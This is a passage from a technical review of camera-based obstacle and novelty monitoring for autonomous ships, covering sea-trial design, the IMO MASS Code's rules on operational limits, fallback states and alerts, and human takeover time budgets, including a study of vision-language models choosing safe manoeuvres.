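All these figures require independent encounters, so the frames of one encounter count only once. Repeated passes by the same container are not fully independent either. If each object makes $m$ passes and the results of those passes have a correlation of $\rho$, a rough equivalent number of independent encounters is

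$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 30 objects, ten passes each and a correlation of 0.5 between passes of the same object, the 300 passes provide about as much information as 55 independent encounters. If the monitor misses none, the data support a miss rate below about 5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent passes would support.

Marine datasets are smaller by this standard than they look. *ABOShips* (2021) draws on 135 videos, but they come from one sightseeing boat on much the same route over 13 summer days, between 10:15 and 16:45, so they include no night scenes or winter light. The 2015 test set by Kristan and colleagues has only 12 sequences, nine of them with obstacles. Its pilot deliberately steered the boat into situations where an obstacle might endanger it, which later trials could copy.

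### Building a sea trial

No published sea trial or operating record appears to give false alarms per hour, missed encounters and warning distances for a camera-based novelty monitor. The closest figures, such as those for the MODS danger zone, are false detections per image around a small boat, from tests that withheld no object types. Reifschneider, who tested a shore-based system, says field trials are still needed, as is work covering several seasons and ports and small craft without AIS.

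Researchers could stage encounters with unknown obstacles as one road study did. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025), a team placed objects such as a computer monitor on quiet roads and drove towards them. The team first checked the labels of two common training datasets to make sure that no test object belonged to a known class. Two spotters watched for traffic, a third person placed the objects and a fourth drove. If a vehicle approached, the team stopped recording and removed the object.

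The researchers recorded 68 staged sequences this way. Several hours of ordinary driving added only two with objects that were already on the road, so waiting for natural encounters would have taken far too long. The study is less useful as a model for measuring false alarms, since it has only two sequences without unusual objects. The 51 sequences in its main test also come from six streets, so they are not fully independent.

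At sea, the team could tow out soft, recoverable mock-ups of containers, logs and capsized dinghies, each floating as low as the real object. Satellite positioning on the mock-up and the ship would give the true distance in every frame. The recovery boat has to stay out of the camera's view, or the monitor may react to the boat. The ship should also make some approaches with no object, randomly mixed with the others, so that the crew cannot predict when an object will appear and nobody can adjust the software settings for it in advance.

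The choice of test objects matters as much as their number. The engineers should search the training images for each object type, including unlabelled examples in the background, and leave the final test types unused until they have finalized the thresholds and filters. If they change the software after it misses an object, they need new object types for the next test.

Testing in more conditions takes more encounters. Four kinds of light (day, low sun, dusk and night) and three sea states make 12 combinations, and 299 encounters in each would total 3,588. A more practical plan is 29 in each, or 348 in total, which would take 116 hours at sea at 20 minutes per approach. If the monitor misses none of the 348, this supports a miss rate below 10% in every combination taken separately and below 1% for the trial's overall mix. A real voyage has a different mix of conditions, so the team would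 have to weight the results to match it. Fog and rain would need further approaches.

False alarms are easier to measure than missed novelties, because the monitor can run on ordinary voyages without the crew acting on its output. Testers should record the hours spent in each combination of light and sea state. Collecting 72 hours of rough sea at night may take a whole winter, while two calm weeks in summer could supply far more daylight hours than the test needs. Someone then has to review every alarm, since an alarm for a floating log or pallet is correct even if the footage was assumed to be normal.

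A miss during those voyages leaves no alarm to review, so the team would need an independent record to find it, such as a human lookout's notes or a second camera system. Even that record will miss some of the same low, dark objects. Natural encounters can therefore show that a monitor fails on something the staged trial left out, but they give only a lower limit on how often it fails.

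## What the rules require when a vessel leaves its limits

The main international rules for autonomous ships are in the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The code sets no limit on a monitor's false alarms or missed encounters, though testers can count both. For a camera system, the most relevant chapters cover what should happen when a ship, or one system on it, leaves the conditions it was designed for.

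### Which ships, and from when

The Code covers cargo ships that come under chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea (paragraph 2.1). Broadly, these are cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. The Code excludes high-speed craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. It also excludes most of the small boats and harbour vessels that supplied the test images for this field.

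The Code applies separately to each autonomous or remotely operated function, even if people on board handle the rest (2.3). The flag state's government decides whether the existing rules are impracticable or insufficient for the ship, and the Code applies if they are.

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives the Code's timetable. The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July as a voluntary instrument. Its provisions therefore use "should", though SOLAS remains binding. IMO plans to start work on a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The Committee kept the target but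 accepted that it may have to revisit it.

Before then, governments and companies are supposed to report how the voluntary Code works in practice, during what IMO calls an experience-building phase. In May, the working group ran out of time to design this phase and left the task to the Committee's next session. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) sets that session for 14 to 18 December 2026, so there is no decision as of early December. The draft instructions for the session include a reporting template, with its data fields, and a specification for the data repository.

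If that template covers false alarms and obstacles noticed late, it could produce the operating records on camera monitors that researchers lack. If it doesn't, governments may write the mandatory Code without those records. DNV, a class society that sets technical rules for ships and inspects them, notes in its summary *IMO MSC 111* (2026) that the Code can be adopted before the experience-building phase is complete.

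### From the camera's limits to the ship's

The Code distinguishes a system's Operational Design Domain (ODD, 4.26) from the Operational Envelope (OE), which describes what the whole ship can and cannot do (4.27). The OE includes the ODDs of all relevant systems (8.3).

Under paragraph 8.3.2.2, a system should operate within its ODD and be able to detect whether it is doing so. This is the closest the rules come to requiring a runtime monitor. If a camera system's ODD sets a minimum visibility, something on board has to measure visibility. The paragraph doesn't mention unfamiliar inputs, which can occur inside the ODD.

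A ship need not stop when one of its systems leaves its ODD. If the ship as a whole can still operate within its OE, it is only in a degraded state (8.3.3). For example, when one of two forward cameras fails, the ship may continue if the other camera, the radar and an operator on shore can cover for it within the limits set in the OE. The OE should allow for every degraded state that designers could reasonably foresee (8.3.1.1).

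A ship that leaves its OE should enter a predefined fallback state (8.4.1). The designers have to work out in advance how the ship enters and recovers from that state, in a form that testers can check (8.4.2). The fallback state must not create an intolerable risk, and if the risk assessment requires it, a ship in normal operation should always have at least two independent fallback states available (8.4.4). The record attached to the ship's certificate has a table for each state's entry conditions and the planned response.

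If the ship deviates from its operational envelope (OE) beyond what any predefined fallback state covers, contingency plans apply (8.5). Under the Code, a system is in an unsafe state when degraded performance has left it outside the OE but not in a fallback state (4.41).

The rules do not use "fallback state" consistently. Paragraph 9.6.2 applies it to a system that keeps working at reduced performance after a failure, which sounds much more like the degraded state in 8.3.3. Chapter 8 is the better guide because it agrees with the formal definition in 4.12.

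### Alerts, awareness and override

A camera monitor can trigger several of the alerts listed in 13.4.1. The system should alert people when:

- the ship enters a fallback state, or recognises that it needs to
- the ship has left its OE and cannot enter a fallback state
- an equipment failure affects the ship's autonomous or remote functions, or significantly raises the risk
- a system critical to the ship's operation exceeds its ODD, or is about to

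The words "about to" mean that the system must predict when the vessel will leave its limits. A monitor that reacts only when visibility crosses the limit can't do this, so trend tests such as CUSUM are useful. Whether an alert is required also depends on whether the camera counts as critical. The camera may be the only sensor that can detect a low-floating container, which is a reason to treat it as critical even though the ship has radar.

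Other paragraphs limit how often the system should interrupt people. One situation should cause no more than one alert where practicable (13.3.2), and the design should keep the number of alerts low, especially high-priority ones (13.3.5). The unfiltered harbour monitor, with its 144 false alarms an hour, would be hard to justify under these principles. In a fog bank, the visibility monitor, the novelty monitor and a drop in detector confidence should together produce one alert where possible. If the same abnormal conditions affect several ships supervised from one centre, the alert should be classed as an alarm (13.4.4).

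Paragraph 16.4.2, on situational awareness, says the navigation system should continuously monitor all the information needed for safe navigation, analyse the current situation and project how it will develop. The system should also make the information and analysis accessible, which for a novelty alarm could mean sending the operator the image region and the score. The definition of situational awareness in 4.33 includes comprehending what the surroundings mean as well as perceiving them. Water-surface segmentation can show that something is floating ahead, and a tracker can project its drift, but neither identifies the object as a container, for example, so the operator may have to interpret the scene.

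A person must also be able to override the navigation system from any location that can control navigation (16.5). The override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls. A button that sends a request through the autonomous navigation software would not be independent, because that software might be what has failed. The crew or remote operators also need ample time and enough information to understand the situation before they take charge (8.7.4). The Code doesn't specify how much time is enough, so this has to be determined by experiment.

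### An unidentified object in clear weather

If the camera system sees something floating ahead on a clear morning and the novelty monitor flags it as unlike any known class, the ship is ordinarily still within both its ODD and its OE. Visibility, sea state and light are all within limits, and the system is meant to find obstacles. Under the Code, responding to the object is then a navigation task. The ship should take timely action based on an assessment of the risk, without creating another dangerous situation (16.4.3). If avoiding the object means departing from the voyage plan, the system should alert the master (16.4.4).

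The answer depends on how the ODD is worded. One developer might define it only by conditions, such as daylight, at least 1,000 metres of visibility and moderate waves. Another might add that the detector works only on boats, buoys and swimmers. Under the second definition, the container takes the detector outside its ODD, and 8.3.2.2 then requires the system to notice this, which in effect requires a novelty monitor. The first definition creates no such duty, but the developer is then claiming that the system can find any relevant floating obstacle in those conditions.

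The first developer therefore has to show that the system finds unfamiliar objects, and the second that the monitor flags them. Neither can treat a drifting container as unforeseeable, because shipping lines report losing containers every year. Under the Code, the test plan should also consider incorrect and unexpected inputs (annex 1, 2.7). An obstacle type withheld from training is a good example.

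If the detector leaves its ODD but the ship can still track and avoid the object by other means, the ship may be in a degraded state and still within its OE. The ship leaves its OE if the situation exceeds what the whole ship can handle. That could happen if debris from a container spill covers the channel, or if the OE requires a remote operator to assess unknown objects and the connection is down.

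Not every novelty alarm should count as an exit from the OE. In the earlier sun glitter example, about 18 false alarms an hour remained after the three-frame filter. A ship that went into a fallback state each time would do so every three or four minutes, and repeated stops in a busy channel are a hazard to other vessels. A limit based on confirmed objects that the ship cannot safely avoid would be more sensible.

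None of these steps works when the system misses something unfamiliar. If the detector and the monitor both miss the container, the ship's software records normal operation until the collision. The ODD checks may all be correct, because visibility is good.

### Thick fog

Fog is easier to fit into the Code because designers can specify it as a limit. IMO's model for describing a ship's operation includes visibility, wind, sea state and day or night as possible environmental limits of the OE (annex 2, 4.2). Suppose the camera's ODD ends at 1,000 metres of visibility, the ship's OE ends at 500 metres, and the risk assessment treats the camera as critical.

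| Visibility | Camera's ODD | Ship's OE | State under the Code | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | Within | Within | Normal operation | None |
| 1,100 m and falling | Within, close to the limit | Within | Normal operation | Camera about to exceed its ODD (13.4.1) |
| 800 m | Left | Within | Degraded state (8.3.3) | Camera outside its ODD (13.4.1) |
| 400 m | Left | Left | Fallback state (8.4) | Ship entering a fallback state (13.4.1) |
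| 400 m, fallback state unavailable | Left | Left | Contingency plan (8.5) | Ship unable to enter a fallback state (13.4.1) |

The 800-metre row is the difficult one. The ship may continue because its other sensors make up for the camera, which is probably true for detecting a ferry but may not be for a container awash. The ship would then formally be inside its OE even though nothing on board could reliably detect one of the hazards the camera was meant to detect.

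The Code's general standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship (6.2). People on a conventional bridge can't see a low container through fog either, but conventional ships sail in fog at a speed that suits the visibility. The comparison therefore supports this arrangement only if the OE lowers the permitted speed as visibility falls, and not if it allows the same speed at 800 metres as at 3,000.

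Everything in the table also depends on measuring visibility correctly. If the estimate is too high, the ship can stay in the degraded row when it should already be in a fallback state.

The two cases can also coincide. If a novelty alarm goes off when visibility is 800 metres, the camera is already outside its ODD, so the developer has no approved basis for trusting the alarm or its absence. The ship should still respond to the alarm, because 16.4.2 calls for continuous analysis of the situation in every mode of operation. But it should not treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that the water is clear.

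### A duty without a number

The provisions on ODDs, alerts and situational awareness give no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate for a camera monitor. Under paragraph 8.3.2.2, a system is either "able to detect" that it has left its ODD or it is not. Every monitor described so far detects some departures and misses others, so one that misses 5% of them and one that misses 30% could both be described as able to detect them.

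The developer instead agrees evaluation criteria with the flag state, using the principles of the Code and a risk assessment (6.2). A fixed rate for cameras would not suit IMO's aim of making the Code goal-based and neutral between technologies (1.2), and there is too little evidence from the sea to choose a sensible number. However, two flag states could approve monitors of very different quality. Comparison with a conventional ship doesn't provide a clear standard either, unless someone first measures how often human lookouts miss low, dark objects.

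Some of the Code's testing and logging provisions could supply the missing evidence. Simulation may form part of the tests but should not replace full-scale trials (annex 1, 3.5), so a monitor could not qualify on synthetic pictures of floating containers alone. Ships should also keep logs for at least 30 days (9.10.2), in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions (9.10.4). Thirty days under way is 720 hours, ten times the 72 alarm-free hours needed to support a rate below one false alarm a day. An operator who wants to learn from rare events would need to keep logs much longer.

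### Fallback states and minimal risk conditions

Engineers were using another term, minimal or minimum risk condition, well before IMO adopted the Code. A ship study on the website of the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) describes a short-route passenger ship, a short-sea cargo ship and an ocean-going cargo ship. For selected functions, it sets the boundaries at which each ship passes from a normal to an abnormal state, and then to a safer one called a "Minimum Risk Condition".

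This sequence resembles the Code's normal operation, degraded state and fallback state, but the terms are not interchangeable. A minimal risk condition is defined by its result, an acceptably low risk. A fallback state is also defined by its trigger, leaving the OE. If a ship slows down because fog has put its camera outside its ODD, an engineer could reasonably say that the ship has reached a minimal risk condition, but if it is still within its OE, the Code treats it as being in a degraded state. A fallback state that meets 8.4.4, however, should also qualify as a minimal risk condition.

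The term has a narrower meaning for road vehicles. The British Standards Institution's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle can't complete its trip. An earlier version from the same year required only a state in which a collision was as unlikely as possible. The earlier wording suits ships better, because a ship that stops its engines drifts with the wind and current. At one knot, it drifts 1.9 kilometres in an hour, which may be harmless in mid-ocean but is dangerous near a reef.

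Japanese guidance uses "fallback" and "ODD" differently from the Code. *Risk analysis procedure for autonomous ships*, from the Japan Ship Technology Research Association (JSTRA), uses "fallback" for countermeasures that reduce risk when a system can't work properly, including when it has left its ODD. At 800 metres of visibility in the fog example, the ship would therefore need a fallback under this manual but not under the Code. The Japanese class society ClassNK has used "ODD" in its guidelines to mean something close to the Code's OE, so leaving the "ODD" there can mean that the whole ship has exceeded its limits.

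DNV's guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships, DNV-CG-0264, and the MASS Code's approval process (6.1.2) are both based on the same IMO circular about approving alternatives to the standard rules. Under both, the developer has to show that an unconventional design is as safe as a conventional one, and the flag state makes the final decision. Most of a risk assessment prepared for one should therefore be reusable for the other, once its terms are changed to match.

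DNV has since added class notations, labels that certify a ship's features, under the name Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships (AROS). DNV chose a "deliberately flexible" approach for them, as Offshore Energy reported. DNV combines the guideline's risk assessment with functional requirements and classifies ships in three ways:

- by function: navigation, engineering, operational or safety
- by category: remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy or full autonomy
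- by where control is located: on board, off the ship or both

An obstacle camera would normally belong to the navigation function. The category affects what a novelty alarm has to achieve. With decision support, the alarm informs a person who is already navigating, while with full autonomy the ship has to respond without waiting for a person.

ISO's vocabulary standard, *Ships and marine technology — Vocabulary related to autonomous ship systems* (ISO/TS 23860, first edition, 2022), is closer to the Code. It includes the terms "operational envelope" and "fallback state", and distinguishes four ways for an operator to control a ship: monitoring, strategic control, tactical control and direct control. It also covers similar vessels on inland waterways, many of which the Code leaves out. A developer who has to satisfy several of these documents should state, for each planned response, whether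 the camera's limits or the whole ship's limits trigger it, because the word "fallback" alone doesn't make that clear.

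## Choosing a safe action and handing over to a person

A ship may have only a minute or two between an alarm and a collision, and the person who should take over may be busy with another vessel. Under the MASS Code, designers plan fallback states and have to decide what the ship does in each one. No action is always safe. Stopping may protect a swimmer ahead, but a stopped ship can drift onto rocks in an onshore wind.

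### Seven possible responses

| Response | Works well when | Adds danger when |
|---|---|---|
| Alert only | The object is far away or well off the ship's path | Nobody answers in time |
| Slow down | The object is uncertain and there is room astern | Another ship follows closely, or wind and current overpower the rudder at low speed |
| Hold position | The vessel has suitable thrusters and open water around it | A swimmer is near the thrusters, or a fire is drifting closer |
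| Stop the propellers | A person is close to them and the water is sheltered | Wind or current carries the ship towards land, traffic or the person |
| Steer away | There is clear water to one side | The channel is narrow, or the stern swings towards a person as the bow turns away |
| Anchor | The water is shallow and sheltered and the ship has to wait | The anchor can't hold, or the ship blocks a channel |
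| Hand over | A person is ready and has enough time | The person has to steer before understanding the situation |

Slowing down is usually a good first response to an unidentified object because it is easy to undo. Rule 8(e) of the collision regulations also requires a vessel to slow down or stop if it needs to avoid a collision or "allow more time to assess the situation" (US inland version, reproduced in OpenJurist's *33 USC 2008*).

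The main danger of slowing down is being hit from behind. If a ship drops from 10 knots to 4 while another ship 500 metres astern continues at 10, the gap closes in 2.7 minutes, or in 97 seconds if the first ship stops instantly. Slowing can also confuse a vessel that is required to give way, because Rule 17 initially requires the ship it is avoiding to keep its course and speed.

Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, gives an example of a dangerous stop. In March 2019, low oil pressure made the engines of the cruise ship *Viking Sky* shut down automatically in a severe gale off Norway. The crew dropped both anchors, but the ship kept drifting and came within about a ship's length of running aground before the crew restarted the engines. Sheltered water had been only half an hour away. Porathe argues that the crew should have had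 the option to delay the shutdown, even at the risk of damaging the engines.

Other rules affect what the ship should do before any alarm. Rule 5, in IMO's *COLREG* (2026), requires a proper lookout by sight, hearing and "all available means". A camera alarm is surely one of those means, so a clear radar screen isn't reason enough to dismiss it. Rule 6, as given on Portreath Harbour's *Section I* page, requires a speed at which the ship can take effective action and stop within a suitable distance. A ship that relies on a remote operator has to allow for that person's response time.

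Rule 19(e) applies in fog when a ship hears another vessel's fog signal ahead or can't avoid a close encounter with a vessel ahead. It requires the ship to slow to the minimum speed at which it can keep its course, and to stop if necessary. The rule doesn't cover a container, which isn't a vessel and makes no signal, so the general duty to keep a safe speed has to apply instead. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 369*, British guidance on navigating in fog, also advises having the engines ready for immediate manoeuvre and warns that radar won't detect every small craft.

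### Letting a model choose among checked paths

Christensen and colleagues at NTNU built a system that chooses a cautious manoeuvre after an alarm and follows it until a person takes over. First, eWaSR labels the water in one picture from a forward camera. The software generates short, straight paths ahead of the vessel and rejects any that leave the water or come within 40 pixels of anything else. It draws up to 15 of the remaining paths on the picture and numbers them, with 0 meaning "hold position".

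A vision-language model receives this picture and returns a number and a brief note on what the picture shows, why that matters and what to do. If the reply is late or invalid, or no path passes the checks, the vessel holds position.

These checks stop the model from choosing a path into a pier, but they rely on the segmentation. If eWaSR labels a low container as water, a path straight through it can pass the checks. The 40-pixel margin also covers less distance close to the vessel. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it corresponds to 4 metres at a range of 100 metres but only 40 centimetres at 10 metres. Christensen and colleagues suggest replacing this check with one that measures distance using radar, lidar or a pair of cameras.

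The researchers tested the system on 40 scenes from one harbour, ten for each of four hazards. The diver flags and people in the water were real, but an image generator added the fires and warning signs. They compared 21 configurations of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all dating from 2024 or 2025. Some configurations were the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

### Describing a hazard is easier than avoiding it

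The first experiment tested whether the models understood the scenes. GPT-5 graded each description from 0 to 1 against a correct answer written by a person. Half the grade was for recognising the hazard, a quarter for explaining the danger and a quarter for proposing a sensible action. GPT-5 itself scored 0.87 with high reasoning effort but took 59 seconds, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds.

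Nearly all the models did well on fires, and most did well on signs, but the best model scored only 0.62 on diver flags. The models missed flags and distant swimmers or mistook them for buoys and clutter. About 64% of the replies on diver flags and 30% of those on people in the water fell in the lowest-scoring quarter of all replies, compared with 1% of those on fires. Some of these low-scoring replies still advised slowing down or keeping clear, which an operator could easily take as evidence that the model had recognised the hazard.

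In the second experiment, at least 11 people viewed each scene, marked every action they found acceptable and picked the best one. An action counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them marked it. Each model answered three times, and the system used the majority choice, or held position if there was no majority. The table compares GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, which did best, with two fixed rules. "Keep to starboard" always takes the rightmost checked path.

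| Scenes with an acceptable choice | GPT-5, low effort | Hold position | Keep to starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Warning sign | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Diver flag | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Person in the water | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All scenes | 68% | 45% | 50% |
| 95% confidence interval | 52–80% | 31–60% | 35–65% |

GPT-5 also picked one of the raters' preferred actions in 48% of scenes, compared with 38% for holding position and 13% for keeping to starboard. But the confidence intervals are wide, and GPT-5's lead is probably somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best of 21 configurations using the same 40 scenes.

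For diver flags and people in the water, the starboard rule did slightly better than GPT-5. The rule ignores where the hazard is, so it might do much worse in scenes with more hazards on the right. Still, the result suggests a design in which a model identifies the hazard and rules that people have approved determine the manoeuvre. A system that held position for fires and signs and kept to starboard for flags and people would have made an acceptable choice in 27 of the 40 scenes, as many as GPT-5. However, this rule was chosen with the results already known, and it would depend on the model to identify the hazard.

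Models that described a scene well didn't always choose a good action. GPT-4.1 described scenes almost as well as GPT-5, but its results on all four hazards matched those of always holding position, so it probably held position nearly every time. Models had instructions to prefer holding position when uncertain. GPT-5's share of acceptable choices fell with more reasoning, to 58% at medium effort and 55% at high effort.

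All three companies have since released newer models, which may recognise more flags and respond faster. But the software offered only forward paths, so even a better model could not have backed a vessel away from a fire.

### Fires and five runs on the water

The third experiment simulated 60 seconds of movement at 1 knot in the ten fire scenes. On average, GPT-5's choices took the vessel 3.5 metres farther from the fire, while keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer and keeping to starboard brought it 2.9 metres closer. One scene accounted for 19.5 metres of GPT-5's total gain, so the average in the other nine was about 1.7 metres. The simulation assumed that the fire stayed in one place. The result suggests that the model tends to choose the right direction, but it doesn't show that the vessel would reach a safe distance.

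The fourth experiment used *milliAmpere1*, a five-metre research vessel, in a sheltered harbour. In each of five runs, a blue buoy carried a diver flag. The researchers raised the alarm by hand each time, so the runs didn't test the NTNU anomaly monitor. GPT-5, at medium effort, took about 30 seconds to choose a path. In one run, it recognised the flag to starboard and chose a path along the middle of the channel. A person in the remote operations centre then took over with a joystick and steered to a dock.

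The method assumes that the vessel starts from rest. The 30-second delay would be more serious if the ship were already moving. At 10 knots, it would travel 154 metres in that time, so the picture would be out of date and some of the paths on it might already be behind the ship.

All five participants docked safely, although three had never driven a boat. But they expected an anomaly, and the researchers brought them to the controls only after the vessel had started its manoeuvre, so the runs are weak evidence of how quickly an unprepared operator would respond. Several participants weren't sure whether the software was steering or only making a suggestion. They also found its explanations too long and missed information on the map while watching the camera view. They wanted the hazard and the planned path drawn on the camera picture.

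The joystick control also needs care. The software combines its own thrust command $\tau_m$ with the person's command $\tau_h$:

$$\tau_d = (1-\alpha)\,\tau_m + (0.5+0.5\alpha)\,\tau_h$$

As the person moves the joystick, $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 over a set transition time. If the software commands forward thrust and the person commands equal reverse thrust, the vessel still gets forward thrust at first, because the person's command has half the weight of the software's. The two commands cancel when $\alpha$ reaches one third, and the thrust reverses above that value. This makes the handover smooth, but an emergency override should cut out the software's command at once.

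### How long a person needs

Zhang and Xu (2025) reviewed 100 studies on making ship automation easier to understand and found that unsafe actions by operators are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) studied both situations in a simulator with 32 participants. Each participant first responded when the system handed over control, then had to notice a second problem without being told.

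Participants performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, had 20 seconds instead of 60, or had no decision support. Watching for 30 minutes instead of five affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Neither experienced navigators nor gamers did better overall, so seamanship alone may not prepare someone for this job.

Shyshova and colleagues published initial experiments on highly automated inland vessels in 2024. According to Christensen and colleagues, these suggest that an operator can need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simplified scenarios. Twenty seconds is therefore an optimistic estimate for an operator who is already at the controls.

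A person elsewhere on board needs much longer. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), surveyed 47 ship's masters about being called to the bridge. In an emergency, they estimated needing 2.9 minutes on average to get there and understand the situation, with some needing up to ten. The estimates barely correlated with experience. In their most stressful calls, the masters remembered having an average of 8.1 minutes before it was too late to act.

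These figures rely on memory and include the walk to the bridge, which a remote operator avoids. But the masters could usually get a briefing from an officer on the bridge, which an autonomous ship can't offer. They rated that officer's handover as fully effective in 27 of 37 stressful cases, but rated the bridge alarms as fully effective in only 18. *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch From an Autonomous Navigation System* notes that an officer taking over from software has to get all the information from the system itself. The alarm screen therefore has to replace the briefing, and an "unknown object" message alone won't be enough.

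### A time budget

At 10 knots, a ship covers 5.14 metres per second. If a model takes 30 seconds to choose a manoeuvre and the operator then takes 20 seconds to take over, the ship travels

$$5.14 \times (30+20) \approx 257 \text{ metres}$$

before a person steers, unless the ship slows down or turns first. In the earlier example, a container awash reached WaSR's minimum test size only at about 220 metres, so a ship that detected it there would hit it before the operator took control.

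The order of the steps affects how far the ship travels before the operator takes over. If the system alerts the operator immediately and runs the model in the meantime, an operator who needs 20 seconds takes over after the ship has travelled 103 metres, before the model has finished. A model that takes 30 seconds is useful only if the operator needs longer than that.

| Who takes over | Time | Distance at 4 knots | Distance at 10 knots | Distance at 15 knots |
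|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator at the controls, alerted at once | 20 s | 41 m | 103 m | 154 m |
| Operator alerted after a 30-second model choice | 50 s | 103 m | 257 m | 386 m |
| Master called to the bridge at once | 174 s | 358 m | 895 m | 1,343 m |

The alarm filter adds to these distances. For an object that waves often hide, the 13-second delay described earlier increases the distance from 257 metres to 324. The ship also needs room to turn or stop after the person takes over.

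Slowing down requires no model, so the ship can start as soon as the alarm sounds. If a small vessel slows steadily from 10 knots to 4 over the 50 seconds, it travels 180 metres instead of 257, and the person takes over at a much lower speed. A heavy ship that loses only 1 knot in that time still travels 244 metres. Large ships therefore need to detect obstacles earlier or go more slowly in the first place.

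Engineers can also use the budget to work out a speed limit. If the system detects an object at range $R$, the response takes $t$ seconds in total, and the ship then needs a distance $d$ to avoid the object, its speed must satisfy

$$v \le \frac{R-d}{t}$$

If $R$ is 500 metres and $d$ is 200 metres, a response time of 63 seconds, including the alarm filter, limits the speed to about 9 knots. If the system has to call a master to the bridge, the response time rises to 187 seconds and the limit falls to about 3 knots. This is a practical way to apply Rule 6 because it makes the safe speed depend on who is available as well as on the weather.

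### What false alarms cost

The earlier sun glitter example had 18 false alarms an hour. If a ship slowed from 10 knots to 4 for two minutes at each one, it would spend 36 minutes of every hour at 4 knots, and its average speed would fall to 6.4 knots. Each unnecessary change of speed also makes the ship's behaviour harder for others to predict.

The effect on the operator may be worse. If a ship meets one real hazard in 100 hours, 18 false alarms an hour would mean 1,800 for each real one, and an operator would soon learn to dismiss them. An operator with ten vessels would get a false alarm every 20 seconds, which is just enough time to complete one takeover. If each vessel instead had one false alarm a day, about one alarm in five would be real, and an operator with ten vessels would get an alarm about every two hours.

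Alarms that clear by themselves can have the same effect even when they are technically correct. Porathe reports that *Viking Sky* registered 18 low-oil alarms on the morning of the accident. The crew in the control room acknowledged each one, and each cleared within seconds. The ship continued into the storm, and Porathe presumes that the crew didn't realise the warnings could lead to a sudden shutdown. A novelty alarm that keeps appearing and clearing as waves hide a container could be as easy to dismiss.

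### Matching the response to the evidence

A graded response makes false alarms much cheaper, because the ship takes a disruptive action only when the evidence is strong. An action is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{C}{B}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the hazard is real, $C$ is the cost of the action and $B$ is the loss it would prevent. If a collision would cost 1,000 units and slowing costs one, slowing is worthwhile above a probability of 0.1%. A sudden stop in a busy channel might cost 50 units and would then need a probability above 5%. Anomaly scores aren't probabilities, so engineers would have to set the real thresholds from trials. A sensible sequence might look like this:

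| Evidence | What the ship does | What the operator gets |
|---|---|---|
| One or two flagged frames | Keeps its course and checks the spot with other sensors | No alert |
| Repeated flags in the ship's path | Slows down if traffic astern allows | An alert with the picture, bearing and distance |
| A confirmed obstacle ahead, or no reply by the deadline | Steers along a checked path or holds position | An alarm and a prompt to take over |
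| No safe path | Enters the fallback state planned for that place | An alarm showing what the ship is doing |

For most passing glints, the response would end at the first step. If an object first appears at close range, the ship has to skip the early steps.

The operator's deadline depends on the distance left. If a ship at 10 knots confirms a container at 500 metres and needs 200 metres to turn, the operator has 58 seconds to respond. Porathe proposes a display that counts down this time, shows what the ship will do when the time runs out, and lets the operator choose another action with one click. The default action has to be safe even if the operator doesn't reply, because the connection may be down.

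Porathe also suggests scheduling operators at different readiness levels, each with a maximum response time available to the ship's software. An operator watching one ship in a narrow channel might have to respond within seconds, while someone supervising six ships in open ocean would have longer. The software could then slow a ship earlier if its operator needs more time. Porathe insists that automation should never simply hand control to an unprepared person.

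### Returning to normal operation

An alarm can stop while a container is still a danger, because the container can disappear behind a swell, into fog or below the camera's view as the ship approaches. Under Rule 8, a vessel that avoids another must keep checking until the other is "finally past and clear". The same standard makes sense for a container, so the tracker should keep estimating its position even when the camera can't see it.

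The threshold for ending an alarm should be lower than the threshold for raising it. If an alarm starts at a score of 5 and ends only after the score has stayed below 3 for 30 seconds, a score that wavers between 4 and 6 won't make the ship repeatedly slow down and speed up. If fog or a dirty lens caused the alarm, the ship should not end it until the camera is back within its limits.

Returning control to the software needs an explicit step too. On the NTNU vessel, control gradually returns to the software if the person doesn't move the joystick for a set time. This is useful if the connection fails, but an operator who lets go of the joystick to study the scene could hand back control by accident. Participants were already unsure who was steering, so requiring the operator to confirm the handover would be safer. If the connection fails, the vessel should enter a fallback state and not resume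 its voyage.

Before the ship speeds up, the software should check the water between the ship's current position and the planned route, because the manoeuvre may have taken the ship somewhere the plan didn't cover. The ship should then return to normal speed gradually, with the monitor running. The operator can label the alarm as real, false or uncertain while they remember the encounter clearly. Engineers ashore need these labels to adjust the thresholds.
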